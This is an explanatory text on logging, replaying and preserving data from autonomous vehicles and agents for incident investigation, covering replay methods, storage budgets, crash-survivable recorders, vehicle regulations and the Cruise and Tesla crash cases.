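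Rechecking a whole patrol can take too long, especially if investigators have to emulate the GPU. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to verify a model's training with less computation. The verifier recomputes only a few segments, chosen at random after the trainer has committed to the record. For the boat, investigators could check every frame around the incident and a random sample of the rest. If 1% of the patrol's scores were wrong, a sample of 300 frames would include at least one wrong score 95% of the time.

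### Finding the first difference

Once a replay goes wrong, everything after that point may be wrong too, so investigators need to find the first cycle that differs. The recorder can save a hash of the program's state at the end of each cycle. At ten cycles a second and 32 bytes per hash, an eight-hour patrol produces 288,000 hashes, or about 9 megabytes.

Suppose the hashes from the boat and the replay first differ at cycle 140,212. The investigators then compare the two runs' inputs for that cycle. If a camera frame differs, they have a recording or loading problem. If all the logged inputs match, the cause must be something else, such as different software, different arithmetic or an input that nobody logged.

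*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar search to settle disputes between companies that train the same model for a customer and get different results. Hashing a model with 8 billion weights takes about 15 seconds, too long to do after every training step, so each company saves a limited number of checkpoints, for example 20. A referee finds the first checkpoint that differs, and the companies rerun only the segment before it, saving 20 more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until they reach a single step. In total, each company reruns less than 6% of the training.

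The companies then hash the inputs and outputs of each operation within that step. To resolve the first difference, the referee may have to recompute one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, but never the whole step. The boat's investigators could use the same method to find the first layer of the network whose output differs.

Hashes work only if correct runs match bit for bit. Arun and colleagues wrote routines that add numbers in a fixed order, which made two language models take 58% and 98% longer to run on A100 GPUs. Without such routines, rounding differences would change the hashes almost immediately and hide any later fault. Rounding the scores before hashing them helps but isn't reliable, because scores as close as 0.93126 and 0.93124 still round to different values, 0.9313 and 0.9312. Hashing the state of the ordinary code is safer, because that code uses the logged scores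 and its state should match exactly.

### Strict and permissive replay of a software agent

*The Log is the Agent* describes a system whose replay can either stop at the first difference or continue past it. Suppose a headquarters uses an agent built this way to read the boat's reports and ask a language model what to do. Event 7 in the log is the request to the model, and event 8 is its reply, "keep watching". During replay, the software looks up the recorded reply by a hash of the entire request, including the instructions and the model's name.

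Suppose the agent reads the computer's clock and puts the time in each request. The original request included 21:04, but the replayed one includes 09:15, so their hashes differ.

- In *permissive* mode, the software finds no matching reply and calls the model again. If the model now answers "send a second boat", the replay continues from that answer without reporting an error.
- In *strict* mode, the software compares each new event with the recorded one. It stops at event 7 and identifies it as the first difference.

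Investigators should therefore start with strict mode. A permissive replay can mix old replies with new ones, and someone who looks only at the final recommendation might mistake it for the original. Permissive mode is useful when an engineer has changed the instructions on purpose and wants to see the effect.

The system's rules forbid agent code from reading the clock or generating random numbers directly, but nothing enforces these rules while the agent runs. Developers should run a strict replay before deployment to catch violations before they contribute to an incident.

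The same log lets an engineer branch off from an earlier run. If the engineer changes something at step 150 of a 200-step run, the software reuses the recorded replies for the first 149 steps and runs live from there. But it has no checkpoints, so replaying a million-event run requires going through all million events.

In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues tested this kind of branching on 536 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. They supplied the recorded replies up to the step where the failure began, then let the models and websites respond live. The same failure occurred in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% when they reran the whole task. Most runs had only two or three steps to reuse, but in those with nine or more, the gap grew to about 26 percentage points. In one attempt, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run.

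Luan and colleagues also repeated each of 54 successful runs three times, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. So if an agent succeeds once after an engineer changes it, the change may not have caused the success.

### Open-loop and closed-loop replay

In an *open-loop* replay, the software receives the same recorded inputs regardless of what it decides. In a *closed-loop* replay, its actions affect what it receives next. *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (Bocchino, Nordmann and colleagues, 2022) describes how the self-driving car company Waymo uses both. Its open-loop tests check the software's response at a single moment in a driving log. Its closed-loop tests start at a chosen moment in the log and continue with simulated data.

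Open-loop replay is enough when the changed result doesn't affect the vehicle's movement. ArduPilot, for example, lets users change a setting and recompute a drone's position estimates from a recorded flight. For the patrol boat, an open-loop replay can show that a threshold of 0.95 would have excluded the fishing vessel, which scored 0.93.

The replay can't show what would have happened next, because the recorded frames no longer apply once the boat acts differently. If the boat had turned away by 20 degrees at 10 metres per second, five seconds later it would have been about 17 metres from its recorded position. A simulator would have to generate new frames and model the fishing crew's reaction. RVPlayer's method could supply the wind, but nobody can recover the crew's reaction to a turn the boat never made.

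The choice of simulator can change the result. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping software drove the same road in three simulators, failing in two and passing in the third.

### Measuring how well a simulator repeats itself

Even a single simulator may give different results when it repeats the same test. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues tested CARLA, a driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine, in *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2022). They set up six scenes with cars, pedestrians or both, half of them with a collision, and ran each test 1,000 times with the same starting conditions and planned paths. They also loaded the computer with other work, up to 95% of its capacity.

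They recorded every position ten times a second and calculated how much each varied between runs. They wanted a standard deviation of no more than 1 centimetre, small enough to tell a collision from a near miss. The largest was 59 centimetres, but it fell to 0.98 centimetres when they kept the load at 75% or less and ignored everything after a collision. Scenes with only pedestrians repeated almost perfectly at every load.

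In one scene, a car hit a pedestrian, and about five seconds later the path of a second, uninvolved car also began to vary. An investigator therefore can't assume that a simulated collision affects only those who collide.

Rare differences are easy to miss. In early tests, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, but the other three differed by about 10 centimetres or more. At that rate, someone who ran the test 100 times would have a 74% chance of seeing no such difference.

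Chance and colleagues used one desktop computer and an older version of CARLA, and their cars followed fixed paths without any self-driving software. But Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, still treat each CARLA run as a random trial, because reusing the seed does not reproduce the run.

Investigators who simulate the boat with a different threshold should run the simulation many times and report the share of runs with each outcome. They should also simulate the original patrol with the original threshold. If the simulated boat often fails to do what the real one did on that patrol, its behaviour with a new threshold is weak evidence of what the real boat would have done.

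### What an exact replay leaves unexplained

A bit-exact replay will give the fishing vessel 0.93 again, but it won't explain why the network gave such a high score. Investigators can cover the mast in the image with a grey patch and run the network again. If the score falls to 0.60, the mast probably mattered, although the network may be reacting to the patch itself. They would need to try several kinds of patch to find out which parts of the image affected the score, and they still wouldn't know what the network had learned about masts.

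Replay also can't recover anything the sensors missed. If the vessel was only 12 pixels wide in the image and glare hid its nets, the replay will have the same limits. Investigators would need another source, such as a harbour camera, to find out what was there.

Replay also cannot show what the operator understood. The log may show that the screen displayed "target, 0.93" and that the operator pressed "confirm" four seconds later, but the operator may have checked the image, trusted the score or looked at the wrong contact. Crews have misread correct data before shoot-downs, so investigators would still have to interview the operator.

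## Choosing what to keep when storage and bandwidth are short

To rerun the patrol boat's neural network exactly, investigators need every camera frame that the network read. Those frames take up far more space than everything else in the log combined.

### The patrol boat's data budget

Suppose each of the four cameras produces 30 colour frames a second at 1920 by 1080 pixels, with three bytes per pixel:

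4 × 1920 × 1080 × 3 × 30 = 746 million bytes per second

That is 2.7 terabytes an hour, or 21.5 terabytes for an eight-hour patrol. *AdaptAV* (2026) gives a similar figure for one such camera, about 1.4 gigabits per second, and reports that H.264, a common video format, reduced the storage needed by more than 98%. The table uses an assumed saving of 98% for the boat and an assumed radio link of 1 megabit per second.

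| Record | Size of one hour | Time to send that hour |
|---|---|---|
| All raw frames | 2.7 terabytes | 249 days |
| Only the raw frames that the network reads, 10 a second from each camera | 0.9 terabytes | 83 days |
| H.264 video of all frames | 54 gigabytes | 5 days |
| 100 random draws a second, at 16 bytes each | 5.8 megabytes | 46 seconds |

If the network scores contacts ten times a second and nothing else uses the cameras, the recorder can drop two frames in three without affecting the replay.

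Real vehicles vary widely in how much data they produce. Choi and colleagues put a full log, without video, at 13.82 gigabytes a day for a PX4 drone and 5.30 for an ArduPilot drone. Even the PX4 log would slightly exceed the capacity of the boat's radio link. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) budgets 54 megabytes per second for each robot after video compression. A single 128-beam lidar (a laser scanner) produces about 1 gigabit per second, according to *Been There, Scanned That* (2025). An older survey, *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020), gives 20 to 40 terabytes a day for a self-driving car.

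Bandwidth is often short on land too. In *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks*, Zhang, Sleder and colleagues (2026) report that almost 70% of upload speed measurements on commercial 5G networks in the United States were below 10 megabits per second, and 90% were below 40.

A slow processor can also lose data before it reaches storage. On one real drone flight described by Choi and colleagues, 85.6% of log events were missing after the operators switched on two detailed logging options. The autopilot gives logging a low priority and skips it when the control software runs short of time. Investigators therefore have to check the log for gaps, even when the settings show that logging was on.

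### Ring buffers and triggers

Regulators often set the minimum data that event recorders in cars must keep. According to *Smart Black Box 2.0* (2021), most of these recorders stop recording when their memory is full, while others overwrite the oldest data in a circular buffer. If the boat has 1 terabyte for the raw frames that its network reads, stopping keeps the first 67 minutes of the patrol and overwriting keeps the last 67.

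The ring buffer is the better choice for a crash, because a crash usually ends the recording before the relevant frames are overwritten. It allows a bit-exact replay from any checkpoint it still covers. But if nobody learns until the next morning that the target was a fishing vessel, the buffer will already have overwritten the frames needed to replay the decision.

A trigger prevents this by moving part of the buffer to permanent storage. *Smart Surveillance* (2024) gives a simple procedure:

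- The recorder keeps the latest second of video in a ring buffer.
- When the trigger fires, the recorder saves the buffer and then every new frame.
- Two seconds after the trigger last fired, the recorder stops saving and starts refilling the buffer.

The two extra seconds stop a flickering detector from cutting one event into several clips.

One second of lead-in would be too short for the boat, because a replay has to start from a checkpoint. If the boat saves a checkpoint every 30 seconds, a window that starts 60 seconds before the decision always includes a checkpoint saved at least 30 seconds before the decision. Keeping another 30 seconds after the decision brings each event to 22 gigabytes, so 1 terabyte holds 44 events. Only what falls inside a window can be replayed, and that replay can be bit-exact.

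Recent work on triggers mostly aims to collect training data. In *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026), Bally, Schötz and Limbrunner ran three triggers on a small NVIDIA computer: one for rough roads, one for braking in the dark, and one for when a detector finds objects such as people or bicycles. In *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026), engineers describe in ordinary language what they want to record, and a language model writes the trigger. *The Smart Black Box* (2019) estimates how valuable each frame is and groups frames from similar driving situations.

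A recorder for investigations should save continuous windows, even if most of the frames are uneventful, because a replay needs every cycle in sequence. Keeping only the useful frames can work for a training set, which can have gaps.

The length of the recording window can matter as much as the trigger. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) gave California regulators the reports from two outside investigations of the crash, one by a law firm and one by engineers.

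According to Luu, the car immediately sent a three-second, low-resolution clip. The car had already begun to pull over by the time the clip reached remote staff, Fortune (2024) reports. Three minutes after the crash, the car sent a 14-second clip that showed the collision but not the dragging. The full 45-second video became available almost five hours after the crash, once staff had taken the car back to a depot and copied its data. By then, Cruise's communications team had drafted a statement that the car stopped immediately after hitting her.

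An engineer worked out that the car had moved again after its first stop before anyone at Cruise had seen the full video. He used technical data that the car had sent to its remote assistance centre, including its path. The patrol boat should send its position, speed and decisions first, since they take little bandwidth, and send video afterwards. Its recorder should also keep saving until the boat has stopped for good. The Cruise car first stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved again and came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact.

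### Logging detections without images

One option is for the boat to save only what its software recognised. At 40 bytes per contact, recording the positions, labels and scores of 20 contacts ten times a second produces 29 megabytes an hour, and the radio can send each hour's data in about four minutes.

Investigators can play back this log. If they have the other inputs to the ordinary code, they can also rerun that code with the logged scores, but they can't rerun the network. They can still learn a good deal without rerunning anything. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a method for finding faults in autonomous heavy vehicles from the incident recording alone.

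A list of detections leaves out whatever the software failed to recognise. In the San Francisco crash, a side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time she was under the car. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her after the impact. An investigator with only a list of tracked objects would not have seen that she was under the car.

A compromise is to save the small raw image of each contact that the network scores. If the software shrinks each contact to 224 by 224 pixels, the images for three contacts scored ten times a second take up 16 gigabytes an hour, less than a third of the space H.264 video needs. Investigators can then repeat the scoring bit for bit, but they can't check vessels that the software never picked out of the frame.

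### The compression trap

Suppose the network reads raw frames but the recorder stores H.264 video. H.264 saves space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice, so the replay gives the network different pixels. The fishing vessel might score 0.88 instead of 0.93. Investigators could wrongly conclude that the software would not have selected the vessel, or that someone had altered the log.

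Zhang and colleagues measured how compression affects a network that finds objects around a car. They were studying remote driving, but their test has the same mismatch as replay from compressed logs, because they used an existing network and compressed only its input. Accuracy fell steadily as compression increased, most for pedestrians and motorcycles. Even the mildest setting, which cut the files to a fifth of their size and left them looking much the same, reduced accuracy. The test used only 81 samples, so the exact losses are uncertain.

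*Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) found that the video format also affects object detection. A detector found fewer objects in H.264 and H.265 video than in MJPEG, which compresses each frame separately. In low-quality H.265 video, bicycles became almost undetectable. Small, distant boats would probably also be harder to detect.

A recording made with lossy compression is good enough for playback, but it supports a decision-exact replay only when the decision margin is larger than the effect of compression. Developers can measure this effect on recorded frames, as they would for GPU rounding, but it can be far larger than the effect of rounding. If investigators compare scores with a tolerance wide enough to allow for compression, they may also accept a forged frame.

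One remedy is to let the network read the same compressed video that the recorder stores. The boat compresses each frame, saves the result, and decodes that saved data for the network. Investigators can then decode the file and recover the pixels that the network received. Three details matter:

- The H.264 standard defines the decoded picture exactly, but JPEG allows small differences between decoders. With JPEG, investigators need the original decoder.
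- The conversion from the video's colour format to the network's must also be the same.
- Most H.264 frames store only changes from other frames, so a saved window has to begin with a complete one.

At 54 gigabytes an hour, video of the whole patrol takes 430 gigabytes, so the boat could keep all of its network's input on a 1-terabyte drive without triggers. But the input would be less detailed, each frame would arrive slightly later, and developers would have to train and test the network on compressed video.

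*OASIS* (2026) suggests that moderate compression reduces accuracy only slightly. The system it describes adjusts the compression between a car's cameras and its processors while the car is running, and on average it cut the data to a sixth with an accuracy loss of less than 1.5%. The same reduction in the frames the boat's network reads would leave 1.2 terabytes per patrol. H.264 at a fiftieth of the original size is much heavier compression, so the boat's developers should test how well the network finds small vessels in footage compressed that much before choosing it.

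### RVPlayer: logging what a model cannot predict

A recorder can also vary how often it takes a reading. RVPlayer, built by Choi and colleagues, logs a vehicle's movement in detail only when the vehicle behaves unexpectedly.

The researchers first fit a mathematical model to data from the vehicle's normal trips. During later trips, the model runs on board and predicts the vehicle's state. For a drone this consists of 12 quantities, such as position, speed and tilt. For each quantity, RVPlayer calculates

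ratio = difference between measured and predicted value / largest normal difference

Applying a standard statistical cut-off for outliers to trial runs gives the largest normal difference. The highest of the 12 ratios sets the logging rate. On a drone whose control loop runs 400 times a second, a highest ratio of 0.1 gives 40 records a second, and any ratio of 1 or more gives the full 400.

These records hold the effect of outside forces, which RVPlayer estimates by subtraction. If the motors should accelerate the drone at 1.0 metre per second squared but it accelerates at 1.6, wind and other disturbances account for 0.6. RVPlayer also saves every command and change of settings, and records positions and sensor readings twice a second.

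During replay, the simulator applies these disturbances and regularly resets the simulated position to the logged one so that small errors do not build up.

If the simulated vehicle crashes as the real one did, RVPlayer looks for the cause by cancelling different combinations of settings changes and adjusting the thresholds of safety checks. It searches for the smallest change that prevents the crash and leaves the earlier part of the trip as it was. Requiring the earlier part to stay the same rules out solutions such as switching off the drone before take-off.

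If the replay does not reproduce the crash, RVPlayer checks whether an attacker fed false data to a sensor. It compares the sensors' readings with the known crash site, then uses a sensor whose readings match the site to check the others.

Choi and colleagues tested RVPlayer on three real drones, a real ground robot, two simulated vehicles and recordings of five car journeys. They report that it found the cause of every attack they studied, without false alarms. For each of 12 attacks on control settings, finding the cause took 112 to 178 replays and between 33 minutes and 2 hours 21 minutes.

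The total of 1,194 attacks makes the test look broader than it was. Of these, 1,146 were the same kind of attack on satellite navigation, applied to the five car recordings at different starting times. Only 48 involved drones or ground robots.

RVPlayer's logs took up 6.57% of the space of a simple log that records every control cycle. RVPlayer added less than 8% to the running time. On one real drone, processor use rose from 55.2% to 57.1%.

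RVPlayer's replay is approximate, with average errors of up to 0.73 metres in position and 6.4 degrees in angle. It therefore meets the standard of same failure and same root cause, but is neither bit-exact nor decision-exact. It could help explain why the patrol boat capsized in a turn, but not why the network chose the fishing vessel, because RVPlayer does not record images.

RVPlayer also depends on a trustworthy log, so it fails if an attacker takes over the control software. An attacker can keep the logging rate low by keeping the deviations small, and investigators may then be unable to tell exactly when the attack began.

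### Errors that set off no trigger

A recorder that saves data only when the system detects something unusual will miss errors that the system does not detect. Suppose the boat saves its frames only when the network gives a score above 0.90. The record will include every fishing vessel that the software wrongly passes on as a target. But if the network gives an armed boat a score of 0.20, the ring buffer will overwrite the frames 67 minutes later.

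The person detector used by Bally and colleagues has the same problem. If it misses a pedestrian, the recorder does not save the frame that would reveal the mistake. Anyone who judged such a detector by the saved frames would find its false alarms but hardly any of its misses.

Triggers that do not depend on the network catch some of these errors. The boat could save its frames when the radar tracks something that the cameras have not found, or when an operator presses a button. It could also save contacts that score between 0.50 and 0.90, which would include many near misses. The boat would still have no record of a vessel that no sensor or person detected.

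Random background samples give a vessel that the network fails to detect a chance of appearing in the record. Suppose the recorder saves 24 ten-second windows at random times during the eight-hour patrol, with a checkpoint at the start of each. They take 60 gigabytes. If an undetected boat is in view for one minute, the chance that at least one window includes part of that minute is about 6%.

Those are poor odds for investigating a particular incident. But if the network makes the same kind of mistake once on each of 50 patrols, the chance of recording it at least once is about 95%. Background samples are therefore much better for finding a recurring weakness than for explaining a single event.

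Someone has to examine the samples, because rerunning the network that failed to detect the boat will only repeat the mistake. People can look through the frames or use a larger network on shore to search for vessels the first one missed.

The recorder should draw its recording times from the patrol's secret key, using its own component number, so that nobody without the key can predict when it will record. The software that Bally and colleagues built can run a function at fixed intervals, which is simpler, but a fault that follows a regular cycle could then fall between the samples every time.

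If the drive has room and the risk of capture doesn't rule it out, the boat can also keep compressed video of the whole patrol. Investigators could then search any moment of the patrol for the overlooked boat, although compression may have blurred a small one. If the network read raw frames, they could rerun the network exactly only when one of the raw windows included that boat.

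## Recorders that survive a crash

The frames saved by the patrol boat's recorder must stay readable even if the boat burns or sinks. Aircraft designers, who have worked on this problem for decades, put heavy protection around the memory and accept that a crash may destroy everything else.

### Inside a flight recorder

*Anatomy of a Flight Recorder* (2023), by the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, calls the crash-protected memory module the most critical part of a recorder and the hardest to make and certify. A typical module has memory chips surrounded by insulation inside a thick metal shell. The connectors, power supply and circuits that collect the data can stay outside the shell, because investigators can read the memory without them. The casing is orange with a reflective strip, and an attached beacon sends a signal underwater for 90 days.

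Crashes often cut the electricity before the aircraft has come to rest. Curtiss-Wright's design keeps working through a 200-millisecond interruption. For longer failures, a recorder needs its own power source, which Acron Aviation offers with one of its current models. On the boat, a battery for the recorder alone would let it save the data it had already received, but the cameras and main computer would stop. The computer should send its data to the recorder every cycle, because at ten cycles a second, a one-second delay could lose the last ten decisions.

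A recorder with its own power can also run for too long and overwrite its record of the accident. *Recorders installation and maintenance thereof*, a proposal from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, includes stopping recorders automatically after a crash. The boat's ring buffer holds 67 minutes of frames, so a damaged boat that drifted for longer with its recorder running would lose its frames of the collision.

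EASA requires designers of large aeroplanes to mount the recorder as far back as practicable, unless engines at the rear could crush it.

### What the memory has to withstand

EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation electronics, publishes the main specification for crash-survivable recorders on crewed aircraft. The current version is *ED-112B* (2023), but international rules are still based on its predecessor, ED-112A. The FAA's *Investigative Technologies final report* advises the US agency to stay with ED-112A because ICAO, the UN's civil aviation body, has not adopted ED-112B.

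These are the levels that Curtiss-Wright and Acron Aviation publish for their recorders. Acron Aviation cites ED-112A for the impact test.

| Test | Level |
|---|---|
| Impact | 3,400 g, in a pulse lasting 6.5 milliseconds |
| Penetration | 227-kilogram weight dropped 3 metres, with a 6-millimetre spike |
| Crush | Load of 2.3 tonnes for 5 minutes |
| Intense fire | 1,100 °C for 60 minutes |
| Long fire | 260 °C for 10 hours |
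| Deep water | Pressure at a depth of about 6,000 metres |

The deep-water figure is the most likely to be out of date, because EUROCAE's *ED-112B Change 1* (2025) altered the pressure and seawater immersion tests.

The impact pulse has the shape of half a sine wave, so the change in speed is

(2/π) × peak acceleration × duration = 0.637 × 33,354 × 0.0065 = 138 metres per second

This impact is like hitting a wall at about 500 kilometres an hour and stopping within 45 centimetres. The two fires test different weaknesses. Insulation only slows heat, so a module that survives an hour in burning fuel may still fail in a cooler fire that lasts ten hours, because the heat has time to soak through.

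ED-112B also covers recording what electronic displays showed the crew and which switches the crew operated. The boat's operator works from a screen too, and a recording of it would show whether the fishing vessel's image was visible when the operator pressed "confirm".

### The lightweight standard

In 2009, EUROCAE first published a second specification, for lighter recorders. According to the manufacturer Appareo's *Understanding ED-155* (2021), EUROCAE wrote it because there was growing pressure to fit recorders in smaller aircraft. It also moved away from requirements written for old media such as magnetic tape. The current version, EUROCAE's *ED-155A* (2025), aims for low weight and low cost. The update addressed image recording, data transmission and electrically powered aircraft.

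A recorder of this class is probably the better model for the patrol boat. If the boat hits a pier at 10 metres per second, each kilogram carries about 1/190 of the energy it would at 138 metres per second. Fire and sinking are more serious threats to the recorder's memory, and a missile strike could exceed either standard. The boat's designers should choose the fire and immersion tests first and worry less about the impact figure.

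### What uncrewed aircraft carry

Small civil drones generally do not have to carry a crash-protected recorder. Neither the US rules for small commercial drones nor the EU rules for low-risk flights require one. For larger drones, whether one is required depends on the aircraft and the terms of its approval.

Military practice is uneven even for crewed aircraft. Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, uses ED-112 as its benchmark but acknowledges that military aircraft are often not designed to meet it. It tells operators to ask for advice before making expensive modifications, because other equipment on the aircraft may already record the required data, or investigators may be able to manage without it.

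With a large drone, much of that other equipment is on the ground. The control station can log the operator's commands, the positions of the controls and the data the aircraft sends back. US Air Force accident boards have relied on such logs to investigate crashes of the MQ-9 Reaper and the older MQ-1 Predator.

The 2006 crash of a civilian-operated Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, shows why the control station's state matters. The NTSB found that the pilot's console locked up and the pilot switched control to the camera operator's console. A lever there that had adjusted the camera now controlled the engine, and its position cut off the fuel. A recorder on the aircraft could have captured the command to stop the fuel, but investigators had to look at the control station to learn why the station sent it. The NTSB later recommended recording drone pilots' conversations with air traffic control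 and with others who support a flight.

The station's log does not replace one on the aircraft. It shows the commands the station sent, which may not match the ones that arrived. It also lacks any camera frames that the aircraft processed on board and never transmitted.

### Small drones and the alternatives to armour

An airliner's recorder typically weighs several kilograms, which is more than many small drones can lift. On an attack drone that explodes on its target, the recorder would also have to survive the warhead's blast. Even if the memory survived, it would be in enemy territory. A protected recorder could cost more than the rest of a cheap, single-use drone and shorten its range.

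Many small drones keep a log on an ordinary memory card. The card has no protection against fire, but it weighs almost nothing and can survive a gentle crash.

Ejectable recorders separate from the aircraft during an accident, so they can avoid the worst of the impact and fire. Searchers then have to find them, and Singapore's aviation regulator, CAAS, requires the ejected container to carry an automatic locator transmitter. The release mechanism adds weight and can fail or go off by mistake.

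| Method | Weight on the vehicle | Cost | Needs a radio link during the mission? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured recorder | High | High | No | Someone has to recover it |
| Ejectable recorder | High, with the release mechanism | High | No, but its locator signal has to reach searchers | Misses anything after release |
| Telemetry | Low if the vehicle already has a radio | Low to moderate | Yes | Loses data when the link fails |
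| Recording at the launch station | None | Low | Only for data from after launch | Lacks most sensor data |

Telemetry is attractive because the record is already stored elsewhere when the vehicle crashes. The patrol boat's 1-megabit-per-second link could easily carry its list of detections, but the raw images of three contacts would need about 36 megabits per second.

Jamming is a harder problem because military drones often have autonomous functions so that they can continue without a radio link. Telemetry is therefore most likely to be missing for the decisions a drone made on its own. The drone can store unsent data and transmit it when the link returns, but this does not help if the drone is lost before then.

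Before take-off, the launch station can save the random-number key, the software, the network's compiled engine file, the maps and every setting. These files are a large part of what re-execution requires, and saving them adds no weight to the drone and needs no radio in flight. Re-execution also requires the sensor data, the received commands and the timing. For a cheap drone, a sensible compromise is to save everything possible at launch, transmit decisions and scores while the link works, and keep recent frames on an unprotected card in case somebody recovers it.

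### Two recorders in a car

Car regulations assign two jobs of a flight recorder to separate devices. One records the crash, and the other records whether the driver or the automated system was in control.

*UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from UNECE, the UN body that oversees international vehicle rules, covers the first kind, called an event data recorder. The recorder starts a record if the car's speed changes by more than 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds, or if a device such as an airbag fires. The car must keep at least three events, and a later event cannot overwrite one in which an airbag fired.

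For the five seconds before the crash, the recorder keeps twice-a-second readings of the speed, accelerator, brake, steering and the status of several assistance systems. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels 14 metres between readings. During the crash, it records the change in speed 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second. It keeps no audio or video, and the regulation excludes the date, time, location and driver's identity.

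The speed trigger could easily miss a collision with a pedestrian. An 1,800-kilogram car that hits a 75-kilogram person at 50 kilometres an hour slows by only about 2 kilometres an hour. The activation of a device to protect pedestrians, such as a bonnet that lifts on impact, also starts a record, but the regulation does not require cars to have such a device.

The second kind of recorder is the data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD. UNECE requires one under UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The DSSAD records when the system switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre, with the reason where one applies. It also records faults and detected collisions. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to one second and a means of identifying the software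 version.

One-second timestamps are coarse when a driver takes over just before impact. The regulation partly deals with this by requiring entries with the same timestamp to show their order. Investigators can also retrieve the crash data together with the DSSAD entries from the 30 seconds before the crash recorder was triggered.

The DSSAD overwrites its oldest entries when full, so its record as a whole doesn't cover a fixed period. A note in the regulation mentions a proposed capacity of 2,500 timestamps, enough for about six months of use. Both recorders' data must survive the impacts in standard car crash tests, which are much milder than the flight-recorder tests.

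Regulation 157 also prevents the automated system from switching on unless the DSSAD is working. A similar rule for the patrol boat would stop its software from relaying targets while the recorder was broken. Commanders might need an exception for self-defence, and the boat could report each use by radio.

### What the 2026 rules add

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving in general. They require vehicles to have a storage system that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight (UN News, 2026). One of the rules' two legal forms is a global technical regulation, which each country has to put into its own law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says the United States almost certainly will not do so.

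The other form is draft UN Regulation 185, which belongs to the same treaty system as Regulations 157 and 160. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object in that period, so it was still pending in early December 2026.

The important change is that a triggering event also makes the DSSAD start a detailed recording over time, so regulators can compare what the system did with what it should have done. TRL, a transport research company, explains this in *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, its advice to the UK government. The working group on recorders agreed in April to make camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Correction to the DSSAD annex in the draft UNR submission* (2026).

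Investigators can compare the images with the objects the car recorded and see what its software missed.

Recording for seven seconds after an impact can still be too short. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco stopped 8.8 seconds after it hit the pedestrian, so a recording triggered only by the impact would have included most of the dragging but ended 1.8 seconds before the car stopped.

Storage that can survive a fire is another gap, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Notes from the 30th (February 2026) session* (2026) lists as unresolved. The working group also postponed deciding what crash recorders in automated vehicles should contain, because their data may overlap with the DSSAD's.

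### Would these records permit re-execution?

None of these records would be enough to run the driving software again. Compare them with what a re-execution needs:

| What re-execution needs | Regulation 160 | Regulation 157 | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact software | No | Version only | Version would have to lead to a preserved copy |
| Sensor inputs | A few vehicle readings | No | Camera images around a trigger |
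| Starting state | No | No | No general requirement for a full checkpoint |
| Random numbers and order of internal events | No | No | No general requirement |

Investigators could run an archived copy of the network on the recorded images and check whether it detects the pedestrian. That would be only an approximate test of one component, because the recorder may have compressed the images and would not have saved the software's state.

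The regulations support playback, which is enough for many disputes about who was driving and whether the car braked. They set minimums, which the format requirements in Regulation 160 expressly allow manufacturers to exceed. Some cars already record far more than any crash-recorder rule requires.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Such a record became central to a US trial in 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

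In *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui used court records, testimony and interviews to reconstruct what happened to the data. The car automatically sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" showing what its cameras had detected. Electrek (2025), which has sharply criticized Tesla's conduct in the case, reports that the car uploaded it within about three minutes of the crash. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did.

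About two months later, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer and its media computer to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data and told the investigator it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

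For years, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024, the lawyers got the two computers back from the police and hired a hacker who specialised in damaged Teslas. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected because starting it could trigger a software update that would overwrite the deleted files. He worked from a forensic copy instead and found the data within minutes, along with the server's confirmation.

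Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers. This is hard to reconcile with an Autopilot engineer's earlier testimony that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for recovering it.

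The jury watched a video made from the snapshot, which showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away while still planning a path through the place where the couple stood. At a steady 62 miles an hour, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. A car braking hard on a dry road needs roughly 160 feet to stop from that speed, so even braking hard as soon as it detected the vehicle would have left almost no room.

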